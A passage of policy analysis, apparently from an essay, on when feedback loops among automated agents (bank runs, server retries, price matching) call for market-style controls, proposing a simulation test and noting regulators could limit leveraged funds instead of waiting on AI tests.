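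These objections are convincing for most shopping, but less so for bank deposits, server retries and price-matching programs. In those cases, one agent's action gives the next a reason to do the same thing, and the responses can come within seconds. Before copying a trading control, a designer should check whether this feedback loop exists. One test is to have a tenth of the agents in a simulation take the same action and see whether the others become more or less likely to do the same. If they become less likely, spending limits and some randomness may be enough.

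Regulators also have to decide how much attention AI deserves compared with simpler programs. The FPC's November record cites recent volatility in South Korea as evidence that daily rebalancing by leveraged funds can amplify falls in share prices. Regulators could limit the size or leverage of those funds without waiting for better tests of AI.
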